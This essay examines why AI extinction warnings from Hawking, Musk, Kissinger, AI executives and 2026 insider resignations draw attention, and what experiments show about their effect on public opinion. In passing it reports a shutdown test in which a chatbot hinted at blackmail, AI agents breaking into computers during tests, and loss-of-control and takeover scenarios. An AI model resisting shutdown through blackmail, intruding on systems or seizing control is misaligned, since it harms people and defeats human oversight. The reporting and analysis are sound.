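# Doomsday warnings about AI from prominent people: why they attract attention and how to assess the risk of extinction

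## The warnings and what they claim

Since 2014, several famous people have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring humanity to an end. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk did so in 2014, and Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, raised a related worry in 2018. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Researchers inside the industry, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave further warnings in September 2026. The press has mostly treated these people with a respect it rarely gives to others who predict doom. However, they do not all predict the same thing, and the short quotations that circulate under their names often leave out the differences.

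### Terms

*Extinction* means the death of every human being. *Existential catastrophe* is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. One example is *disempowerment*, in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors, who might in time rebuild. Researchers set different thresholds for "a large share", so an estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe means little without its threshold.

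Speakers also differ on who or what would do the damage. *Misuse* is harm that people do deliberately with AI, for instance by having a system design a virus. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whatever its makers wanted. The two problems need different remedies. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, but it would not prevent an owner from using an obedient system to kill people, and keeping criminals away from AI would not help against a system that its operators could no longer control. The two can overlap, for example if someone deliberately builds a system that nobody can then switch off.

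Many fears about losing control of AI concern *superintelligence*, an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One proposed route to it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or another existential catastrophe, though people use the term for different outcomes and time periods.

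### Hawking, Musk and Kissinger, 2014 to 2018

On 3 August 2014 Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, used Twitter to recommend *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes this tweet and a second one, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and called that outcome "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests mass death, while the boot loader metaphor suggests, more vaguely, that AI would replace humans.

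Hawking's best-known warning about AI dates from 2 December 2014: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He had already warned about AI that May, in an article with other scientists in a British newspaper, according to The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*. The December remark answered a question about the new software that predicted which words he wanted to type. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he thought the primitive AI of the day very useful. He feared a system able to match or surpass people, which would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" while humans, held back by slow biological evolution, "would be superseded". He was outlining recursive self-improvement. It is less clear whether "superseded" means dead, but the Associated Press, in *Hawking* (2014), took the warning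 to mean that the human race could "become extinct".

By the end of 2014 Musk had also called AI "our biggest existential threat", a phrase the BBC quoted in its article on Hawking. On 15 July 2017 he told the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that "AI is a fundamental existential risk for human civilization." The quote appears in a legal blog's transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, and in a radio report, WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, gives a catchier version, "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", which is missing from the transcript. Musk argued that governments had to regulate AI before an accident, whereas they could wait to regulate cars and drugs until after the damage because crashes and faulty drugs hurt some people without endangering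 society as a whole. He also argued that no AI company would slow down alone because its competitors would crush it.

Four months later, Hawking addressed the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in a recorded message. UPI (2017) gives his famous warning in full. He said that AI could turn out to be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" unless people learned to prepare for its dangers and avoid them. Leaving out the "unless" turns a conditional warning into something closer to a forecast. His examples included two kinds of misuse, autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many", as well as an AI with a will of its own that might destroy humanity. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, quoted him as saying of the outcome, "We just don't know." Munich Startup also quoted him as saying, "I am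 an optimist".

The same uncertainty about AI can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on who expresses it. In his Lisbon speech, Hawking said that nobody could know whether AI would help people infinitely, sideline them or "conceivably" destroy them. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, had said almost exactly the same thing to the BBC three years earlier, in 2014, but the BBC's article presented him as more hopeful than Hawking.

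In April 2018 Musk appeared in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine. He said that a human dictator at least dies, but an AI never would, and people would face "an immortal dictator, from which we could never escape". Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* gives this wording; Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, has "can never escape". Musk led up to the line by warning that "one company or a small group" might develop a godlike superintelligence and take over the world. Elsewhere in the film he described an AI that destroys humanity for being in the way of its own goal, as road builders destroy an anthill without hating ants. The film therefore contains two warnings, one about power-hungry humans and one about an indifferent machine, and the line about the dictator does not clearly belong to either.

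Kissinger was the least technical of these speakers and the most open about it. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, he admitted his "lack of technical competence in this field" and explained that he had nearly skipped the conference session that first alarmed him, a talk about a program learning the board game Go. In his most quoted line, he asked whether human history "might go the way of the Incas", who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He regarded AI turning on its creators as science fiction and thought it more likely that a system would misinterpret its instructions because it lacked context. *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (Hui, 2019) dates Kissinger's essay to June 2018. It reads the essay as arguing that machines are overtaking human reason and that the age needs new ideas to replace those of the Enlightenment, a philosophical claim that does not depend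 on anyone dying.

### The "cool apocalypse"

In July 2018 an unsigned article discussed Hawking, Musk and Kissinger together and asked why so few people laughed at their warnings. The article said that cartoonists mock the barefoot man whose sign announces that the end is near, but when celebrities predict doomsday, "it's a cool apocalypse". Its subtitle asked whether being cool made the apocalypse any more likely. "Cool apocalypse" has since served as a label for a doomsday prediction that earns prestige instead of ridicule because of who makes it.

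*AI machines taking over the world?*, the Mind Matters article, comes from the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The center is part of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, and it asks readers for donations in the name of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". It therefore has a stake in machines never equalling people, just as AI companies have a stake in the opposite. The article's objections are that human-level intelligence is closely tied to consciousness, which nobody can define; that AI researchers have made failed predictions since 1956; that talk of a future technology without limits is magical thinking; and that most predicted doomsdays don't happen because unforeseen decisions and events intervene.

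These objections deserve an answer whatever their author's motives, but the quotations in Mind Matters make Hawking, Musk and Kissinger sound more certain, and more alike, than they were. Mind Matters left out the "unless" that qualified Hawking's "worst event" and the company or small group that might create Musk's dictator. It also presented Kissinger's question as something he had come forward "to worry" about.

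### The statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement declaring that the world should give priority to reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should to other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The chief executives of three companies building the most advanced systems also signed, namely Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader of Meta had signed.

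The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and its sponsors left these out deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), added that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might get them talking. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas the public will treat as respectable.

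People who sign such a text take extinction seriously enough to rank it with nuclear war as a priority. Their signatures don't show which danger they have in mind or whether they think extinction is as probable as nuclear war, although the center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported that the "numerous pathways" Hendrycks listed for a broadcaster included a form of misuse, people using AI to make bioweapons. In the press release he also counted "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, next to misinformation, which is a much weaker sense of the word than a permanent loss of control over the future.

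### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had worked there, and earlier at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His most widely shared claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

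In that line, Coxon is describing what his colleagues think. He shares their fear, but he was more exact about it in interviews. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* includes the remark alongside the posts. His concern was a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he was not giving a date for anyone's death.

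Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Financial Express stressed that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic forecast, and that he considered the risk from existing models low. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* misreported his estimate as under 10%.

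Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, backed the estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight* the following day. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that when asked how an AI could do it, he named persuasion, engineered viruses and cyberattacks. Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* reports that he told *The Atlantic* later that month that a much smarter system might take control from people because "that's the way to get stuff done". In October he said that humanity would be "toast" unless developers made AI care about people, according to International Business Times' *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). Yet he does not call himself a doomer. *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026),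 from the Hungarian news site 444, summarises a *Guardian* interview in which he said that AI might still bring a bright future. In that interview he expected a smaller disaster that year or the next, such as a worldwide power cut or a week without payment systems, from which the world would recover.

Published reports turned other warnings into statements about extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) cited the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Irreversible loss of control is disempowerment, and therefore an existential catastrophe, but it does not necessarily end in extinction.

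News reports drew opposite conclusions from an interview with Gates. In excerpts that NBC released on 25 September, he said that AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths". He added that "it's pretty hard to get to 100%", but that there had never been a weapon as powerful as ill-intentioned people with the latest AI tools. *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) quoted all of this, but its opening sentence said that Gates "can see a future where AI wipes out humanity". The next day, The News International published *AI won't wipe out humanity, Bill Gates says* (2026). Gates had said neither. He had described the deaths of about one in eight people alive, and had called killing everyone "pretty hard" rather than impossible. He was more direct about causes in the full interview, which aired on 27 September. "There is not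 a current risk of these AIs getting completely out of control," he said, and he feared that the "ultimate doomsday scenario" was distracting people from criminals and terrorists. The Bulgarian report *Бил Гейтс предупреди кое е най-страшното за ИИ* (2026) quotes him in English.

### Different outcomes, causes and periods

Headlines about AI doom can cover quite different claims, such as Musk's "immortal dictator", Hubinger's "kill all humans" and Gates's "a billion deaths". Musk described disempowerment, because people would still be alive under the dictator. In his warning, a small group causes this by building a superintelligence, and he gave no date. Hubinger warned of extinction within ten years, caused by future systems that nobody yet knows how to align. Gates warned of a global catastrophe that malicious people could cause with tools already on the market.

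An argument that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others. Proof that no virus could reach every isolated community would weaken one of Hubinger's routes to extinction but wouldn't affect Gates's warning about a billion deaths. Proof that AI systems will always obey their owners would remove Hubinger's main worry but make the small group Musk warns about more dangerous. Because the claims differ, the speakers can't be counted as agreeing on a single prediction. Newspapers set Gates beside Hinton that September, but Gates thought the scenario that frightened Hinton was a distraction from the urgent one.

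This leaves the questions of why people listen to these warnings when they ignore so many other predictions of the end of the world, and whether the warnings are right. Gates's fame helps explain why journalists wrote about a single sentence of his before the interview had aired, but neither his fame nor a careless headline changes what a terrorist could do with an AI system.

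## Why the press and the public pay attention

Hawking praised existing AI when he spoke to the BBC in December 2014, but the BBC put only his warning in its headline. Two days after the interview, Skeptic's *Beware the Dystopian Visions of Celebrity Scientists* (2014) quoted that headline next to an older one about Hawking's suggestion that a visit from aliens might go as badly for humans as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans.

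Four factors may explain such choices: the speaker's fame, the attention bad news attracts, a plot familiar from film and religion, and surprise that the warning comes from people who build the technology. The last doesn't apply to Hawking, who didn't build AI, but it matters a great deal for the warnings of 2023 and 2026.

### Fame earned in another field

In his *Skeptic* essay, the science writer Mike McRae used the term "expert-creep" for when scientists celebrated in one discipline make public statements about another. He blamed the media's love of sound bites and figureheads more than he blamed Hawking. When a reader objected that Hawking had as much right to an opinion as anyone, McRae replied that celebrity set Hawking apart from the average AI expert, because experts struggle to find the time to explain to a lay audience why a famous person is wrong. Most people know that Hawking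 was brilliant but can't check whether his brilliance extended to computers, so his prestige carries over to his statements about AI. Kissinger is an even plainer case, because others quoted him even though he admitted that he lacked technical competence.

Press coverage of a person also leads to more coverage. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) traces press coverage of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that machines will far surpass human intelligence and that people will live forever by copying their minds into computers. *Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil in 2009. The writer did not share his views and quoted several opponents, but the profile gave Kurzweil another place to make his case, and the *Chicago Tribune* promptly quoted it. Even sceptical coverage therefore helped him get more coverage. Kurzweil's forecasts are mostly hopeful, so this process doesn't depend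 on predicting doom.

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, had just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A single video that it paid an established creator to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science show that it sponsored had 1.8 million. ControlAI therefore reached far more people through other people's channels than through its own. The figures don't measure whether viewers took the message more seriously because they admired the presenter, since a channel with millions of subscribers draws large numbers to almost any subject. It is plausible that people listen to a physicist on AI because of his physics, but this remains an inference.

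### Bad news and extreme wording

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of research in psychology and the media, summarises studies of how editors select the news. The studies found that editors give more prominence to stories that are negative, large in scale or unexpected. The extinction of humanity is as negative and as large in scale as a story can be.

The best measurement of how negative wording affects readers comes from Upworthy, a website famous for click-bait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed each visitor one of them at random and counted the clicks. For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained the records of 22,743 such tests from January 2013 to April 2015. They discarded the tests that did not compare different headlines, many of which varied only the picture, and kept 12,448 tests with about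 53,700 headlines. They used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. Because all the headlines in a test led to the same story, any difference in clicks had to come from the presentation rather than the event.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. Visitors clicked on an average headline 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. That increase would matter to a website with hundreds of millions of page views, but it could hardly make an obscure warning famous on its own.

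The study also found that headlines with more words associated with fear received slightly fewer clicks. This contradicts the common belief that fear sells, and Robertson and colleagues had predicted the opposite before they saw the main data. Words associated with sadness attracted clicks, while those associated with anger had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear may increase sharing more than clicking, because people click in private but share in public. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found what its title states, but for negative news in general, not frightening news specifically. If the researchers' suggestion is right, a headline about human extinction may spread because people want others to see it, even if many of them would rather not read the article.

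Matias (2024), one of the researchers who had published the Upworthy records, later reported that 22% of the tests might not have been properly randomized. The likely cause was a web cache that showed everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results.

None of the Upworthy research concerned AI. The closest thing to a test on an AI warning is an anecdote in the *Inquirer*'s report. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot, threatened with shutdown, hinted at blackmail. Few people watched it. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. The case is instructive because only the title changed, but there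 was no control group, and YouTube might have begun recommending the video anyway. Creators also have more reason to tell this kind of story when the new title works.

### A story from religion and film

Geraci, a scholar of religion, explains the appeal of predictions about intelligent machines differently. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, the human body is frustrating because it learns slowly and dies, but technology will soon create a virtual paradise that people enter as software. Almost none of these writers believe in the God of the Bible,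 but in his 2010 paper Geraci argued that they gain "cultural authority" by borrowing the themes of salvation.

This account fits Kurzweil better than it fits Hawking. In the religious tradition, the end of the old world leads to a better one, whereas Hawking and Musk warned of an end with nothing for humans afterwards. Fiction helps connect the hopeful version to the bleak one. Geraci points out that novelists such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow wrote about uploaded minds and superintelligent machines but looked for what might go wrong, since trouble makes a better plot. Their readers still became familiar with the ideas. An essay in the British magazine Prospect traces an older line of stories from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* of 1818 to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* of 1920, in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity, and on to the *Terminator* films.

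Reporters can convey a doomsday warning about AI in one sentence because readers who have seen a film about machines turning on their makers can fill in the rest of the story. A warning about errors in a pension fund's software, for example, would take several paragraphs to explain why it matters. The anthropologist Beth Singler studies how people use religious ideas to talk about AI. The introduction to her interview in Farsight's *Deus in Machina* describes people reaching for "familiar symbolic frames" to explain what AI means and where it is taking them. Geraci and Robinson observed in 2019 that growing press coverage had brought notoriety to the apocalyptic side of popular science and entertainment about AI.

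If religion shapes the reception of these ideas, countries with different religions should receive them differently. Geraci offers Japan as an example. Shinto allows that spiritual power may reside in manufactured objects, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, priests sometimes performed rituals to welcome them. But in September 2026, news of Coxon's resignation travelled well beyond the Christian world. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported it in *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, and the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức in *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*. This doesn't refute Geraci, because Islam has its own last judgement and Hollywood films play everywhere, but news outlets evidently don't need a Jewish or Christian background to run the story. Geraci's evidence also comes from books and their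 reception in the press, and he did not measure whether people who know the religious story pay more attention to the one about AI.

### Makers who warn against their own product

Companies usually tell the public that their products are safe. The company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement did the opposite, which made the story unexpected, the third quality editors look for.

A warning is even more surprising when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still had a stake in the industry because he owned shares in OpenAI. In the thread, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his own shares for a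 1% better chance of survival and that he and his colleagues were simply scared.

They were answering a suspicion that has followed such warnings for years, that they are a sales pitch. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) repeated it a month later. Who is right hardly affects how much attention the warnings get, because newspapers report a manufacturer's admission that its product is dangerous, and they also report the scandal if the admission is insincere.

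Surprise should wear off with repetition, though. By 2026, AI researchers had been leaving their companies with warnings for at least two years, yet Coxon's thread spread much further than the earlier warnings.

### Why people mock the street preacher and quote the physicist

A barefoot street preacher with a sign and a physicist on television may both warn that the end may be near, but the physicist's apocalypse seems "cool" and the preacher's seems a joke, largely because of their social positions. An editor would have to justify printing the preacher's message but can attribute the physicist's to a famous scientist, which makes it news whether or not the claim is true.

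Scientific vocabulary also helps these warnings attract attention. Hawking spoke of biological evolution and of machines redesigning themselves, where a preacher would cite scripture. Geraci argues that popular science gives old religious themes the authority of science. But the scientific language is more than presentation, because people can test a claim about what software can do in a way they can't test a claim about divine judgement. This is a fair reason to treat the two speakers differently, though listeners may respect the scientific claim before anyone has tested it.

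Doomsday preachers also face ridicule when the date they announced passes, but Hawking and Musk named no date. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the field's ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future, and suggest that AI can be viewed as a millenarian project, like a movement awaiting the end of an age. The warnings of 2026 were less careful about dates. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". But both said what AI *could* do, so humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove them wrong about the risk. Leaving out a date protects a speaker from embarrassment, but it is not evidence for or against the danger.

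Finally, few reporters can argue with a computer scientist about AI. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* claims that celebrity pundits can count on journalists who haven't examined the problems and don't want to, because doomsday is easier to sell than a theorem about the limits of computation. *Prospect*, whose politics are very different, makes a similar complaint. When Hinton backed the 10% estimate on *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." *Prospect* also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, reporters too readily believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, and label everyone else a sceptic.

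Some journalists clearly did have questions, and one stunned reaction on live television can't show that journalists in general had none. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asked where the researchers' probabilities came from and pointed out that most of the researchers knew little about the fields in which they imagined the catastrophe starting. It also reported that Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but found his account of the companies plausible. Other criticism did not dispute the danger itself. In the headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) faulted Coxon for not telling people what to do about it. Bender's complaint therefore holds for only some of the coverage.

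### How an unknown researcher reached 169 million views

A warning can attract attention even if the person giving it is not famous, as Coxon's did. He had been active on X only since January 2026 and had hardly appeared in public before. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*, he drafted the thread, revised it several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, hoping it would go "a bit viral".

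Fame did help spread Coxon's warning, but it was mostly other people's fame, and it came after the warning was written. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal technology blog (paddo, 2026), reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. Within ten minutes of the thread appearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known former OpenAI researcher, had shared it with his 50,000 followers. The billionaire investor Bill Ackman and the politician Andrew Yang commented on it, and by the next evening Coxon was on CNN.

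Published figures for the thread's reach differ because they cover different posts and dates. The opening post, in which Coxon announced his resignation, passed 90 million views within 24 hours, according to *Kleine Zeitung*, and had 169 million on 13 September, according to paddo. The third post, which contains the words "kill us all", had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. These are all counts of views on the platform, so they don't show how many people read the posts.

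Coxon's status as an insider can't fully explain those numbers, because insiders had resigned with warnings before. Paddo puts the resignation of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, at 6 million views, and that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, at about 1 million. These figures come from a single blogger, but the gap between them and Coxon's would be enormous even if they were wrong by a factor of several. Paddo's explanation is that the companies' staff stayed silent after the earlier resignations, whereas this time senior staff said publicly that Coxon was right. *Zeteo*'s article gives this some support. Hubinger endorsed the third post 83 minutes after it appeared, and two days later his reply had 40.2 million views, well above the post he was answering.

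However, the three resignations differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the cause. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a milder charge than gambling with everyone's lives. Coxon had an interview ready and friends waiting to share his posts. The success of his posts is poor evidence that their wording caused it, although *Kleine Zeitung* credits the wording when it calls them perfectly prepared for X's algorithm. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compared two methods of estimating the effect of wording, using 7,797 experiments at Upworthy and 153,787 at 398 news outlets. The first method compared headlines that happened to do well or badly, and the second used random tests. As the title indicates, the first can mislead even about whether a kind of wording helps or hurts.

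### A prepared audience or more credible news

*Prospect* asks why Coxon had such an impact when his claims were not new. Its main answer is that the public has "been groomed for years to respond in this way". It argues that the technology industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a myth of its own genius, and that journalists have few resources for challenging it. The essay also briefly suggests that the posts may have been the final straw after a period of growing unease about AI.

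A simpler explanation is that the warning had become easier to believe. That summer, AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests, and in the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth such incident involving its own models, as The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* notes. *Kiến Thức*, drawing on reporting by the *Guardian*, gives cases of misuse and unexpected behaviour as one reason the warnings attracted attention. It quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, as saying that control problems are moving from hypothesis to reality. The article adds that the incidents don't mean existing AI can cause extinction.

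The simpler explanation accounts better for the timing. The incidents fell between Sharma's resignation in February 2026 and Coxon's, so they can explain at least part of why the attention came in September. The stories about rebellious machines, the prestige of Silicon Valley and the shortage of technically trained reporters can't explain the timing, because they were all in place when Leike resigned in 2024 and when Sharma resigned.

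*Prospect*'s explanation better accounts for the form the attention took. Break-ins by software are a reason to worry about computer security, but the public conversation that September was about human extinction, and it began with a resignation rather than a break-in. The old story may well have suggested to people where the incidents were leading. The two explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the view counts how much each contributed.

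The evidence is much stronger for some mechanisms than for others. Large randomized experiments support the idea that negative wording attracts readers, but they used ordinary news. The evidence on AI warnings consists of ControlAI's viewing figures, Spartz's change of title and a comparison of three resignations, none of which separates one cause from another. The influence of religious stories is inferred from texts, and the effect of a maker's surprising candour is inferred from what editors generally favour. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could show the same warning to randomly chosen readers under the name of a famous physicist, an unknown AI employee or a street preacher, with and without news of a recent incident, and count how many in each group read on or passed it to a friend.

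## What the warnings do to public opinion

People who have just read or watched a warning that AI could end humanity tend to rate the danger higher than they did before. Several experiments have found this, though most used small or unrepresentative groups. Researchers know much less about how long the change lasts, whether a famous speaker increases it, and whether worried people go on to vote or campaign differently.

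### Experiments with a single warning

In a study published in 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each participant watched a video or read an article about the danger, such as a video billed as Elon Musk's "last warning" or a CNN report headlined "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race". Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before the warning to 20.3% after it, according to the organisation's *Paper Summary*. Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to end humanity, and on average 40% of them added AI to the list or moved it up after the warning. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

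Everyone in the study saw a warning, so without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the warning and how much came from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. The Existential Risk Observatory did not check whether the effect lasted. It also had a stake in the result, because it campaigns against existential threats and considers it "imperative" to educate the public about them. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. When the Observatory posted its results on an online forum, one reader pointed out that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and that 74% of them had chosen Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

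Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied an audience that had come to hear about the subject. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after the event. These respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to hold them back.

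*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The groups had started from similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' increase.

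One plausible explanation is that an argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it. Newcomers may also hold their opinions less firmly and be more willing to agree with a speaker who is still in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this kind of social pressure, and that people who choose to attend a talk with such a title are unusual. They treat people's increased confidence as further evidence that they really changed their minds. It may be, but newcomers gained the most confidence, and they did so after about an hour's exposure to the subject, centred on an advocate for one side.

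Counterarguments can reverse the effect. In an informal series of online polls, two researchers asked about 570 Americans for the probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment before and after each read one argument that AI is dangerous. In the first round, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. In the main round, 500 people read arguments without the objections. Of these, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. That is far less than the Observatory found, but a short written argument is a much weaker treatment than a television report.

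The same polls give a reason to distrust people's own accounts of what persuades them. As a control, one group read that AI might contribute substantially to music production, which has no bearing on the risk of extinction. Participants rated this the third most compelling of the eleven arguments.

### Whether a famous speaker helps

Advocates often appeal to the number of experts who are worried. In the informal polls, this argument was the worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. But the text told participants that experts put the risk at around 5%, and half the participants had started at 11% or above. Anyone in that half who trusted the experts would have had to lower their estimate. The argument may have done badly because people trusted the experts, so the result doesn't show that the public ignores them.

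The polling company YouGov ran a cleaner test in April 2023, although it concerned a policy rather than the risk itself. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans one of three questions, chosen at random, about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. When the question only described the pause, 57% supported it. Support was 61% when the question added that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% when it also included critics' reply to the leaders' letter. About 330 people answered each version, so a difference of four points could easily be chance.

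Hawking's influence is even harder to isolate. The CNN report about him did especially well in the Observatory's study, and a reader on the forum credited his reputation as a genius and his lack of political enemies. Another reader disagreed because the report featured the writer James Barrat, an excellent speaker, and his appearance might explain its success just as well.

In April 2023 the Observatory repeated its study with 350 Americans and seven other media items, this time also asking whether they trusted the outlet. After an item from *The Economist*, 52% of participants ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction, compared with about 30% after items from Fox News. More than 80% expressed some trust in *The Economist*, while 55% to 62% expressed some trust in Fox. The Observatory concluded that trusted sources may be more persuasive. On its other measure, however, Fox's video raised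 the average estimate of the risk by about 8 percentage points, as much as *The Economist*'s item did. The items also differed in content, which may matter more than the outlet.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

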